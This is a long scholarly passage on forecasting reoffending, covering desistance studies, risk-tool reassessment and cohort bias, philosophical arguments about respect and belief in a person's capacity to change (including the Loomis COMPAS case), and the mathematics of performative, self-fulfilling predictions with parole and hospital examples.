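Gottfredson and Hirschi would reply that men with more self-control are more likely to marry. Comparing a man with himself answers that objection, because a fixed trait is the same before and after the wedding. It doesn't rule out that a man started to settle down for some other reason and then married. That would be a problem for anyone hoping to reduce crime by encouraging marriage, but it makes little difference to the narrower question of whether people change, because the man's own behaviour changed in either case. The sample is a more serious limitation, because the men were white and grew up in Boston before the Second World War, when early marriage and steady manual work were more common than they are now.

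Other researchers have looked for change in how people see themselves. In *Making Good* (2001), the criminologist Shadd Maruna compared the life stories of people in Liverpool who had stopped offending with those of people from similar backgrounds who had not. Those who had stopped tended to describe a good "real me" that circumstances had led astray, and they often wanted to use their past to help others. Those who were still offending tended to describe themselves as having little control over what happened to them. The interviews show how people understood their own stopping, but they can't establish that the new story came first, since a person may stop offending and only then find a way to explain it.

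Sorting and real change may both be happening. Kurlychek studied people with felony convictions in Essex County, New Jersey, over 18 years. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, she found that some stopped offending at once, while others kept offending at first but became less likely to do so over time. The first group would look like the low-risk half of the example above, while the second would have to include people whose own risk fell.

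Nobody can confirm desistance on any particular day, though, because a person who has stopped for good looks the same as one who has paused. The Cambridge Study in Delinquent Development, which followed boys from London, included five men who averaged almost six convictions each in their late teens, then went seven to ten years without one before being convicted again. Such cases seem to be rare, but they are why researchers in this field speak of probabilities even after long periods without a conviction.

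### Whether a tool can tell who has changed

A tool that uses only clean time gives the same estimate to everyone with the same record and the same clean time. To distinguish between them, it needs information about their current lives. Probation and parole services already collect some of this, because officers meet people regularly and can rescore dynamic factors.

The criminologists Nicole Frisch-Scott and Kiminori Nakamura tested whether adding clean time improves such scores. They used data on 25,000 people whom Pennsylvania paroled between 2006 and 2008 and reassessed for risk every year. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, yearly scores predicted reoffending better than a single score from before release, and adding clean time improved the prediction further. Clean time was most useful to agencies that assess people only once. Frisch-Scott and Nakamura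 did not test why risk fell, but they mention sorting and changes in people's lives as possible reasons.

*Examining Changes in Offender Risk Characteristics and Recidivism Outcomes* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and VanBenschoten, 2016) is a larger study of reassessment. It covers 64,716 people who were assessed twice, on average nine months apart, with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which US federal probation officers use. Nine of the PCRA's 18 possible points are for dynamic factors: work and education, drugs and alcohol, friends and family, and attitude to supervision. Of those who started in the high-risk category, 38% had moved to a lower one by the second assessment. Work and education scores improved most often.

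Cohen and colleagues then checked who was arrested in the year after the second assessment, using the 32,647 people with a full year of data. Among people who started as high-risk, police arrested 49% of those who stayed in that category and 33% of those who had moved down. Among those who started as moderate-risk, the figures were 49% for people who had moved up, 30% for those who had stayed and 18% for those who had moved down. Among people who started as low-risk, those whose scores fell were no less likely to be arrested, presumably because their risk was already so low.

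These large differences support reassessment as a way to improve forecasts, but they are weaker evidence that the PCRA detects change. Officers sometimes misjudge people, and some who score high on the first assessment were never high-risk. Their scores will tend to fall to a more accurate level on the second assessment, and they will also have fewer arrests, even though they haven't changed. Two assessments can't separate this correction from real improvement. The sample also leaves out 43,038 people who had no second assessment, including many high-risk people whom courts had sent back to prison and many low-risk people who had finished supervision successfully.

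More frequent assessments help with the first problem, and they can pick up events that matter for only a few weeks, which researchers call acute factors. Lowenkamp, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing Community Supervision Through the Application of Dynamic Risk Assessment*, had officers go back through old case files month by month. Anger, access to potential victims and low mood were each associated with an earlier arrest for violence. Current employment problems were not, even though employment is a standard dynamic factor. Because officers worked from old files, and the researchers had deliberately selected many people with violent arrests, the findings are more a reason for further testing than a basis for action.

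Lloyd, Stone and Coulter (2024), in *Enhancing Criminogenic Needs Assessment with Regular Reassessments of Acute Dynamic Risk*, ran a test of that kind in Oklahoma. Officers scored 244 high-risk people on a short list of such factors about once a month, and on the PCRA roughly every six months. When the researchers used both the first and the latest score on the same scale to predict any failure on supervision, the latest score predicted failure and the first added nothing detectable. This was close to a direct test of the claim that an old assessment measures the wrong thing, and the result supported it.

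The result has two weaknesses. First, 79 of the 126 failures were revocations, in which a court ends someone's supervision, often after a report from the probation officer. An officer who thinks a man is getting worse may both raise his score and report him. For new crimes, of which there were only 47, updating the monthly list still improved the forecast, but updating the PCRA did not clearly do so. Second, Lloyd helped write the manual and training programme for the monthly list. Lloyd and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

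The warehouse applicant has no probation officer, so his evidence of change would have to come from him. RAND tells employers that good performance in earlier jobs and completed training programmes are useful signs of low risk, and Bushway's statement adds a year in the same job. *Criminal Records, Positive Credentials, and Recidivism* examined people who had been refused clearance to work because of a record and had sent in evidence of rehabilitation when asking for reconsideration. Recommendations from employers and completed programmes made officials more likely to clear them, but none of the evidence predicted less reoffending within this group.

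A likely explanation is that everyone in the study had gone to the trouble of contesting a refusal. If persistence is itself a sign of low risk, the people who appealed may already have been so alike that a certificate added little. The act of appealing would then be more informative than what the appeal contained. Employers who give weight to certificates may also be rewarding people who are good at collecting them. Clean time is free and harder to fake, and it has the most evidence behind it of all the signs of change considered here.

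### When the tool is out of date

A tool can count a man's clean years correctly and still be wrong about him because society has changed since its makers collected their data. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, tested this on 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. Sampson, who studied the Massachusetts men, was one of the researchers. They trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied them to people born in the mid-1990s.

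The models were well calibrated for the older group. For the younger group, a standard model using factors such as sex, race, self-control and family poverty overpredicted arrest by about 89%. Where it predicted a 40% risk, the actual rate was about 21%. A model with 35 factors did better but still overpredicted by about 56%. The error appeared among white, black and Latino people, and it persisted when the researchers added arrests in adolescence. The models could not account for the fall in crime and arrests across the whole generation.

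The overall rate was lower, and the factors had also changed in how well they predicted arrest. Montana and colleagues trained a model on the younger group itself and compared the quarter of people it ranked as riskiest with the quarter chosen by the older group's model. On average, the two lists shared only 53% of their members. Scaling down every score from the old model could have corrected for the lower rate, but it would have left many of the wrong people at the top.

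The sample came from the general population, so the size of the error may differ for people who already have a record, though Montana and colleagues expect the same problem for them. The problem is especially awkward for the reset principle, because Bushway and colleagues recommend using at least ten years of conviction records to estimate long-term risk. Anyone who follows that advice in 2026 has to rely on people convicted in 2016 or earlier to learn how people fare after ten clean years. Regular checks against recent arrests or convictions can show whether the tool is still right about the first year or two. For later years, its makers have to assume that people convicted today will fare as the earlier group did.

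## The view that people are owed belief in their capacity to change

Suppose a parole board has a tool with none of these faults. Its data are recent, it counts clean time, and regular checks show that it is calibrated. It gives one applicant a 60% risk of a new conviction within three years. The man tells the board that he will not offend again, and he means it.

A forecaster would treat this statement as one more piece of evidence, possibly a weak one. Suppose 40 of 100 such men will stay out of trouble, and 32 of them would sincerely say what he said. Of the 60 who will reoffend, 42 would sincerely say it too. Then 42 of the 74 men who say it will reoffend, so his promise lowers the forecaster's estimate of his risk only from 60% to about 57%.

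Some philosophers think the board owes him more than this calculation. He has told its members what he is going to do, and they have treated his words as a symptom. These philosophers disagree about what the board owes him.

### Treating someone as an individual

People who complain about risk scores often say that the scores fail to treat them as individuals. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, bases this complaint on autonomy. In outline, he argues that people shape their lives through their own choices and remain able to make new ones. Respect requires anyone who judges them to take both their past choices and this ability into account.

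He turns this into two conditions, which Beeghly (2018) quotes in full in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*. The character condition requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has used their autonomy to shape their life, if that evidence is relevant and reasonably available. The agency condition forbids judging a person's choices in a way that disparages their capacity to choose.

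The character condition doesn't support ignoring the man's convictions, because his crimes were among his choices. But it requires the board to weigh his later choices too, so members who read the score and skip his prison file would violate it.

Whether a 60% score violates the agency condition is less obvious. Beeghly imagines somebody who expects her to pick up a baby at a party. They treat her as having no choice if they expect it because they think biology compels women to love babies. But if they expect it only because women tend to love babies, they allow that she may choose not to. By this test, the board can accept a score of 60%, or even 95%, without disparaging the man. It would disparage him if it concluded that he was a born criminal who could not do otherwise.

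The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has a simpler account, on which we treat people as individuals if we use all the relevant information reasonably available to us. A board that had read the whole file would meet this standard. Eidelson objects that this reduces the complaint to a general duty to think carefully. Beeghly adds that the account doesn't explain why judging a person carelessly wrongs them, when nobody thinks that judging a cup carelessly wrongs the cup.

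Munch and Knudsen challenge Eidelson's account in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, pointing out that someone who wrongfully locks a man up violates his autonomy without necessarily overlooking his individuality. They propose that treating people as individuals means taking due notice of their agency, which includes their beliefs, desires and intentions. On their account, the applicant's stated intention matters even if it hardly changes his score. They also quote the philosopher David Wasserman, who objects to reasoning that ignores a man's "capacity to diverge from his associates or from his past".

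### The participant attitude

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson contrasted two ways of relating to people. When we take the participant attitude, we respond to people's actions with gratitude, resentment, hurt or forgiveness, and we expect them to answer for what they do. In the objective attitude, we see a person as someone to manage, treat, cure or avoid.

The relevant part of his argument starts from the premise that ordinary human relationships depend on the participant attitude. The objective attitude, if we take it fully, excludes resentment and gratitude. It suits people who are not fully responsible because of who or how they are, and The Open University's guide to the essay gives a child and an addict as examples. But people do not belong to that group just because their behaviour has causes. So we should not make the objective attitude our standing attitude to ordinary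 adults.

A board member who takes the participant attitude will ask the applicant to explain himself and will feel let down if he breaks his word. One who takes the objective attitude will ask only which conditions would reduce the risk. The participant attitude includes blame, so it isn't always gentler.

Strawson thought that we can take the objective attitude towards normal adults for a while, and one reason he gave for doing so was that it can aid policy. The board can therefore consult a risk table without wronging the man in Strawson's sense, but it would go wrong if it dealt with him only as a risk.

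### Promising against the evidence

The applicant has a problem of his own if he knows about the 60%. The philosopher Berislav Marušić describes it in *Belief and Difficult Action* (2012), and it amounts to a dilemma:

1. If a person promises to do something but believes the evidence that he will probably fail, his promise is insincere.
2. If he believes that he will succeed, his belief goes against the evidence.
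3. So a promise to do something that he will probably fail to do is either insincere or irrational.

This would condemn many ordinary promises. *The Promising Puzzle* gives promises to stay faithful, to be on time and to quit smoking as examples.

Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, rejects the second horn of the dilemma. He agrees that the belief goes against the evidence but denies that this always makes it irrational. He argues that if it is up to us whether we do something, our reasons for doing it partly determine whether it is rational to believe that we will. The applicant may have excellent reasons to stay out of trouble, such as wanting to live with his daughter. On Marušić's view, the applicant can then rationally believe that he will stay out of trouble.

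Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, ask how someone can consider evidence when deciding what to do without turning the decision into an estimate of what they will do. In their example, a runner enters a marathon that assigns starting places by lottery. She can only estimate her chance of getting a place, but she decides whether to train. Similarly, the applicant can estimate his chance of finding work, and he can learn from other men's failures that he should avoid his old friends. But if he also estimates whether he will commit another burglary, he treats his own choice as something that will happen to him.

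Many philosophers hold that belief should follow the evidence, even belief in a person's capacity to change. Some of them reply that hope is enough, because a man can seriously decide to give up crime while hoping, without believing, that he will succeed. Others suggest a more modest promise. In *Promising to Try* (2015), D'Cruz and Kalef defend promising only to try when there is a significant chance of failure.

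Marušić (2017), in *What's wrong with promising to try?*, answers that someone who promises to try can present a choice as a matter of circumstances beyond their control. If the applicant promises only to try, he can break into a house and then say that he tried. This objection seems right about burglary, which is up to him, but less convincing about keeping a job, which depends partly on his employer.

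But the board isn't making a promise, and what the man does isn't up to its members. Marušić's argument lets the man believe against the evidence because the action is his own, and *Belief and Difficult Action* leaves aside how the person who receives a promise could rationally trust it. To apply to the board, the argument needs another premise, such as that taking a man's word means regarding his future as up to him. Marušić and White later developed a Strawsonian account of how beliefs can wrong people. Jorgensen cites that account among works which hold that viewing someone as predictable means regarding them as a thing that external pressures determine.

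Even with that premise, the person who believes a promise may not be the one harmed if it is broken. A woman who trusts her husband's promise to quit smoking mainly risks her own disappointment. If the board believed 100 men like the applicant and released them all, about 60 would commit new crimes, against people who had no part in accepting the promise. It is hard to see what would entitle a public board to risk a stranger's safety on somebody's word, even though a private person can risk her own interests on it. This objection is weaker when the likely crime is shoplifting than when it is assault.

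### Faith in people and beliefs that wrong them

Another argument, from Preston-Roedder's *Faith in Humanity* (2013), starts with the observation that many people we admire had a profound faith in others' decency. After segregationists killed four girls by bombing a church in Birmingham, Alabama, Martin Luther King Jr. insisted that even the most misguided "can learn to respect the dignity and worth of all human personality". Viktor Frankl returned to psychotherapy with a similar faith after two and a half years in Nazi concentration camps. Preston-Roedder argues that this faith is part of what makes such people admirable, and is therefore a virtue rather than mere naivety.

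King's statement is about what people can learn, not how many will, so a board member could fully agree with it and still accept the 60%. To conclude that this applicant probably won't reoffend, she would need faith that he will use his capacity well, which is a stronger attitude and more likely to conflict with the evidence.

The difference matters because people also change for the worse. An applicant with a 10% risk is as free to choose crime as the man with a 60% risk is to avoid it. If respect only means leaving someone's future open, the board must also allow that the low-risk man may turn violent. An argument from autonomy therefore gives the board no more reason to expect change for the better than for the worse. Anyone who wants the board to expect the better outcome also needs something like Preston-Roedder's faith in decency.

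Nor does everyone want others to regard them as changeable. A cashier who has been honest for twenty years may take offence if her employer reminds her that she could still become a thief. She wants credit for her constancy. The applicant wants something similar for the future, since he has promised to hold to a decision, and he is asking the board to believe that he won't change his mind. (Conflicts between a person's earlier and later wishes come up again with AI assistants.)

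Rima Basu argues that a belief can itself wrong someone. In "Doxastic Wronging" (2019), she and Mark Schroeder imagine a person with a drinking problem who has been sober for eight months. At a reception, a visiting speaker spills wine on the person's sleeve. At home, their spouse smells the wine and concludes that they have been drinking again.

The argument from the case is that the sober person has good reason to feel wronged by the spouse's belief. The spouse has not done anything yet, but she seems to owe an apology for what she believes. So some beliefs wrong people, even if no one acts on them.

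An obvious objection is that the spouse had good evidence, since she knew about the drinking and could smell the wine. Perhaps she was only unlucky, or her mistake was not asking. Basu and Schroeder reply that a belief can require more evidence when it risks wronging someone. If so, the spouse wasn't yet justified in her conclusion, and what she owed her partner doesn't conflict with what she should have believed.

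This reply gives the applicant some protection. A board member who moves from "60% likely" to "he will do it again" has drawn a damaging conclusion on weak evidence. But she can keep the 60% estimate, which is well supported, without drawing that conclusion. Basu's argument is much stronger against concluding that he will do it again than against estimating how likely it is.

### The Loomis case

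The best-known legal dispute about such scores arose in Wisconsin, where Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to crimes related to a drive-by shooting. The judge ordered a report that included scores from the risk tool COMPAS, which rated Loomis as high-risk on all three of its scales. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, had warned against using it for sentencing, but the judge referred to the scores and gave Loomis a sentence in the maximum range.

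Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, think Loomis was wronged, because respect for people requires treating them in ways they could reasonably endorse. They find the case puzzling because he may not have been worse off. He plausibly received the sentence he would have received anyway, and he is white, while critics accuse COMPAS of disadvantaging black defendants.

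Rubel and colleagues consider three things in deciding whether someone could endorse a scoring system: how reliable it is, whether it scores people on factors they are responsible for, and how much is at stake. COMPAS was right in about 68% of cases, according to researchers associated with Northpointe. Its questionnaire asked how old defendants were when their parents separated and whether a parent had ever been in jail. The stakes were years in prison. Rubel and colleagues think Loomis could more plausibly have endorsed the tool for its intended uses, such as deciding who would benefit from drug treatment.

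Loomis also couldn't find out how COMPAS had produced his scores, because the method was a trade secret. Rubel and colleagues argue that this affected his agency by leaving him less able to decide what to do, such as whether to appeal and on what grounds, and less able to understand one of the most important events of his life. They think he had a claim to that understanding even if it would not have helped his case.

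The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. It reasoned that Loomis could check most of the inputs, since they came from his criminal history or his own answers. But it agreed that a sentence based on a COMPAS score alone would violate his right to an individualised sentence. It also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required reports containing the scores to include warnings about the scores' limits. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

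These limits also reduce the risk of what Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering. In their example, a business owner who wants to dismiss her older staff hires a consultant she knows will recommend it. She can then present the decision as the consultant's. A parole board could do the same by refusing an applicant and attributing the decision to a neutral, scientific score, even though its members chose to use the score and set the cut-off. Rubel and colleagues don't think the judge in Loomis's case did this, because he explained his other reasons.

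### Which facts a court may use

Duff objects to treating people as dangerous before their own crimes have shown that they are. Jorgensen notes that this objection doesn't help people who have already been convicted, such as the parole applicant. She therefore looks for a right that people keep after conviction, and proposes a right to a fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of law. On her account, other people's wrongdoing can't justify extra burdens on the applicant, even if those people resemble him.

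Jorgensen permits a predictive factor in criminal law only if it meets three conditions:

- People can deliberately control it.
- The public knows that courts use it, and can criticise the practice.
- Any extra burdens that people can't avoid are outweighed by benefits to those same people.

The applicant's past crimes may pass the test of control, since he could have avoided them, but his age, sex and neighbourhood fail it. Some factors he can control are also doubtful. Jorgensen quotes the legal scholar Barbara Underwood, who warned against using behaviour that people generally regard as private. Marriage is an example. Married men offend less, but a parole score that rewarded marriage would put official pressure on the applicant to marry.

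These restrictions would reduce accuracy. Age is among the best predictors of reoffending, and Jorgensen doubts that a tool limited to permissible factors would predict well enough to justify its use. A board that followed her rules might be unable to obtain the accurate 60%. She is more hopeful about financial crime, where offences are more predictable and harm more victims, and where suspects can usually bear some extra scrutiny.

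Sabera (2025), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, thinks Jorgensen concedes too much, because factors that seem to be under a person's control often aren't. For example, somebody who grew up in a high-crime area is more likely to have friends with arrest records. Sabera applies Eidelson's two conditions to punishment. The character condition ties punishment to what a person has done. The agency condition requires courts to recognise that a man with violent desires can reflect on them and control them. Sabera concludes that courts should punish only the guilty, never more than their crimes deserve, and never because of a prediction.

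Eidelson's conditions alone don't support such a broad ban, since he allows statistical evidence and, on Beeghly's reading, a forecast can leave a man's choice open. The ban depends mostly on the idea that punishment must fit the crime. That is a strong reason for it at sentencing, where extra years for a high score would punish a man for crimes he hasn't committed. It is a weaker reason at a parole hearing if the full sentence was no more than he deserved, because refusing parole doesn't add to that sentence.

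Sabera accepts that the rule has drawbacks for others. It would forbid locking up a convicted person solely because of a high risk that he will incite genocide. It would allow detention in rare cases where someone's own suspicious actions show that they pose a grave danger, and Sabera notes that many such actions, like preparing an armed robbery, are already crimes. A potential victim might reply that acting on a sufficiently accurate forecast would protect her just as well as acting on evidence of preparation. Sabera would have to answer that the state owes people more than safety.

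### The belief that adults do not change

Many American prison sentences are longer than retribution alone would explain. Hanan (2019), in *Incapacitating Errors*, traces them partly to a popular theory that actions reveal character and that adults don't change, so past crimes show who will be dangerous in future. Labels such as "career criminal" express this theory, and some states have used them to justify life sentences for repeated nonviolent offences.

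American law once took a similar view of some children. In the 1990s, commentators warned of young "superpredators", but research on adolescent development later helped persuade the Supreme Court and many states to limit life sentences for juveniles. Hanan wants a comparable shift for adults, based on evidence from neuroscience and psychology that adult brains and personalities keep changing, partly in response to their surroundings. The law would then presume that prisoners will return to society, and judges would make only modest predictions about them.

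This evidence can't show that the board's 60% is wrong, since the score already accounts for men who change. But it is a reason not to treat a three-year forecast as a permanent fact about the man, particularly since most people with a record eventually stop offending. Hanan also argues that harsh prisons can change people for the worse, so part of the 60% may reflect what happened to him in prison, and the state would bear some responsibility for that part.

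### Whether respect limits predictions or only treatment

Much of the conflict with forecasting would disappear if respect applied only to how the board treats the man and not to what it predicts. Jorgensen defends a version of this reply, arguing that even if predicting an offence from statistics isn't disrespectful, using the prediction as grounds for harming someone can be.

Jorgensen's reason is that a belief strong enough to justify harm should be resilient, meaning that little new information would overturn it. Suppose the board refuses parole to anyone with a risk above 50%. If a firm job offer would reduce an applicant's risk from 60% to 48%, the belief that he is too risky to release is not resilient, even if the 60% is accurate for the group. The board should find out whether he has such an offer before it keeps him in prison. She thinks statistical evidence alone is never resilient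 enough.

The reply is more convincing for software than for people. Basu's example depends on a spouse, whose good opinion matters to the person she suspects. COMPAS has no opinion of anyone, so its score can't be a failure of trust. A board that persuaded itself that the risk was 20% might also deny the applicant the supervision and help that a man with a 60% risk needs.

But making a prediction can also be a way of treating someone. A board member who tells the applicant that he will probably be back in prison is already treating him as someone likely to fail, and may discourage him. Designers also act when they choose a tool's inputs. If they leave out everything he did in prison, they make the character condition harder to meet, and they are responsible for that even before a board sees the score.

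Trust is the hardest case for the reply. A board member who believes the man probably won't keep his word can't honestly tell him she is sure he will. She can still say that the choice is his, and that she is willing to release him based on his promise, with conditions in case he breaks it. That is less than the belief he asked for, but it may be all that a stranger responsible for other people's safety can offer.

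So the board can accept the 60% estimate and still owe the applicant a hearing, a chance to correct the inputs, an explanation of any refusal, and an account of what would lead to a different decision next time. Meeting these obligations doesn't determine whether it should release him now. A 60% risk of shoplifting is a poor reason to keep a man in prison when he has served nearly all of the sentence he deserved, but a 60% risk of serious violence is a much better one, even if every member of the board believes that he could choose otherwise.

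## The view that a prediction should be judged by what it brings about

The Brier calculation for a group with a 30% rate assumed that 30% of its members would repeat their behaviour whatever the forecaster said about them. That may not be true. A 60% score may discourage the parole applicant or deprive him of a job that would have kept him out of trouble. The score would then have caused part of the 60% risk.

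People who judge predictions by their effects can accept that the 60% is accurate. They object that its accuracy doesn't show whether a different score, or no score, would have been better for the man and the people he might rob.

### Public forecasts that come true

The sociologist Merton (1948) gave such cases their familiar name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. He meant a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make the belief true. In his example, an invented bank fails because its customers hear that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. He mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination, according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter by Michael Biggs.

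Economists have worried that publishing a forecast can make it false. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described, and concluded that nobody could make such forecasts with theory and statistics alone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the debate from there to replies in 1954 by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and by Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts.

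In their argument, R(f) is the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes f, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if R(f) = f. When f is 0, R(f) can't be lower than f, and when f is 1, R(f) can't be higher. So if R has no jumps, R(f) must equal f for some value of f, which means at least one forecast would come true if published.

But a correct forecast may still do harm. Suppose a parolee's chance of reoffending is

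R(f) = 0.2 + 0.5f

where f is the score that the board announces. Without any score his risk is 20%, and every ten points of score add five points of risk, perhaps because employers see it. The only forecast that comes true is f = 0.4. If the board announces 40% for each of 1,000 such people, 400 will reoffend, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Yet only 200 would have reoffended without it. An auditor who compared scores with outcomes would find nothing wrong.

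A score can also reduce reoffending. If high scores bring help instead of rejection, the formula might be R(f) = 0.6 − 0.5f. The forecast that comes true is again 40%, and 400 people in 1,000 again reoffend, but 200 more would have done so without the score. Checking calibration therefore can't distinguish a score that doubles reoffending from one that cuts it by a third.

### Stable and optimal models

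*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning, where one model scores many people and its owner retrains it on new data. Its main device is D(θ), the distribution of records and outcomes that arise when people act on a model with parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. In ordinary machine learning, this distribution is the same for every θ.

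Let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the average error, or loss, of model θ on the data that arise when people act on model φ. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Perdomo and colleagues then define two ways in which a model can be best. A performatively stable model θₛ has the lowest loss of any model on the data that θₛ produces:

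θₛ minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) over all θ

A performatively optimal model θₒ has the lowest performative risk, where each rival is tested on the data that the rival would produce:

θₒ minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ

In the parole example with R(f) = 0.2 + 0.5f, the model is a single number, f. The stable score is 40%, because that is the best forecast for people who have received it. Substituting the reoffending rate into the Brier formula gives an average squared error of 0.20 + 0.1f, which is 0.24 at the stable score and lowest, at 0.20, when f is zero. The optimal score is therefore 0%, even though 20% of the people who receive it will reoffend. Its error is smaller because it lowers the reoffending rate, and a rate of 20% is easier to predict than one of 40%.

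Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the names "learning" and "steering" for the two ways to reduce performative risk. If φ is the model now in use, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Learning reduces the first term by fitting current conditions better, and steering reduces the bracket by changing those conditions. Suppose the board has been announcing 40% and considers announcing 0%. On its present data, the new score does badly, with an error of 0.40. Once the board adopts it, the steering term lowers the error by 0.20, to 0.20, which is below the old score's error. Nobody could have learned from the old data alone that the error would fall.

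### When retraining settles down

The usual response to changing data is to retrain, which means choosing as the next model θₜ₊₁ the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ)). A board that starts with data from before there were scores will announce a 20% reoffending rate. It then observes 30% and retrains, observes 35% and retrains again, and continues through 37.5% towards 40%. Each retraining corrects an honest mistake, but more people reoffend each time.

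Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most the distribution can move per unit change in the parameters. The distance between two distributions is the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns one into the other. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

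For the squared error in the parole example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves with each retraining. Retraining converges in this example because a ten-point change in the score moves the outcome by less than ten points.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For example, a programme might always prevent reoffending but admit only people with risk scores of at least 50%, while everyone left out reoffends. If the model gives everyone a score of 100%, they all enter the programme and nobody reoffends. The retrained model then gives everyone a score of 0%, so nobody gets in and everybody reoffends. The scores will alternate between 100% and 0% for as long as the owner keeps retraining.

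A milder version can occur in hospitals. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes models that predict which patients will need to return soon after discharge. Staff follow up with the high-risk patients, and fewer of them return. A model retrained on those results will underestimate the risk of similar patients who receive no follow-up.

In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain why stable models are attractive in practice. A model's owner can check that it is stable using only the data that arise under it, but to check that it is optimal, the owner has to know how every other model would do on the data it would itself bring about. Owners will therefore often stop at a stable model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such models to echo chambers, because the data from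 a stable model never give its owner a reason to doubt it.

The difference between stable and optimal models matters little when predictions have only a weak effect. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between the two models is at most proportional to ε, the strength of that effect. In the parole example the effect is strong, and the two scores are 40 points apart.

The framework has two gaps that matter for people with a past. The first, which Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) point out in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, is that it compares models only with one another and not with using no model, so it can't express the effect of introducing one. In the parole example, that effect is the 200 extra people who reoffend.

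The basic version also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever models were used before it. But if a man lost his job because of last year's high score, lowering his score this year won't give him the job back. Later researchers have added a state that carries over from one period to the next, and a theory of people who change surely needs one.

### Why accuracy cannot pick the outcome

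Some predictions have more than one stable value. Suppose employers reject everyone with a score of 50% or more, and the chance of reoffending is 20% for people below that line and 60% for the rest. A score of either 20% or 60% will then be accurate if the board announces it, and retraining will keep whichever one the board reaches first. A board that starts at 45% will end up at 20%, and one that starts at 55% will end up at 60%.

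Both scores are perfectly calibrated, so calibration gives no reason to choose one over the other. The lower score has the smaller squared error, 0.16 compared with 0.24, but only because rates near 0% or 100% are easier to predict than rates near the middle. If the two rates were 40% and 90%, the errors would be 0.24 and 0.09, and a board that minimised error would choose the score that makes nine people in ten reoffend.

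Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returned to Morgenstern's question and proved a much stronger result than the one from 1954. He showed that a forecaster can always find accurate predictions efficiently, however the predictions affect outcomes. This holds even when a small change in a prediction makes outcomes jump, as might happen when a school gives extra attention only to pupils below a cut-off. "Accurate" here means that the forecasts match the outcomes on average, overall and within a large collection of subgroups that the forecaster picks in advance.

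The method makes forecasts one at a time, records each outcome, and chooses the next forecast so that past errors can't build up in one direction. It then keeps all the rules it used and picks one at random for each new person. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of people observed. The proof assumes that a forecast changes only the outcome and not the person's recorded features. The method also needs the outcomes of its forecasts, which would be slow to collect for reoffending within three years.

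A forecaster sometimes has to choose between forecasts at random because no single forecast would be accurate. In Perdomo's example, the chance of the outcome is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it when the forecast is higher. Every fixed forecast is therefore off by one point. But a forecaster who announces 50% to half the people and slightly more than 50% to the rest will be right on average.

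These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless for telling who will have the outcome. Their squared error is about 0.25, the highest any forecast could have in this example. If the forecaster had told everyone 0%, 1% would have had the outcome, and the squared error would have been 0.01.

In terms of parole, calibrated forecasts lead to half the parolees reoffending, when a different announcement would have led to only one in a hundred. But that better result is no more accurate than a much worse one. If the board announced 100%, 99% would reoffend, and the squared error would again be 0.01. To prefer the result with less crime, the board has to care about crime as well as error. The mathematics allows this, because the loss can count crimes instead of mistakes, but somebody has to choose that loss.

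### Accurate models and harmful treatment

Medical researchers have closely studied how accurate predictions can lead to bad outcomes, because doctors use predictions to choose treatments. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and it reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it was helping.

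Some invented figures show why the hospital might not notice. Suppose 60% of patients with slow tumours survive six months, treated or not. With fast tumours, 40% survive if treated and 20% if untreated. While the hospital treated everyone, the gap between the groups was 20 points. Under the new policy it is 40 points, so the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better. Researchers call this ability "discrimination", and hospitals often check it when they monitor a model.

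A calibration check would catch the problem at first, because the model predicts a 40% survival rate for these patients, but only 20% of them survive. But if the hospital responds by retraining, the new model will correctly predict 20%, and withholding treatment from such patients will look even more reasonable.

Better discrimination isn't always a bad sign either. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, a wider gap would mean that the newly treated patients were living longer. If doctors give effective treatment to the patients with the worst outlook, the gap narrows and the model appears to get worse. A hospital that judged the model by its discrimination might then abandon it even though it was helping patients.

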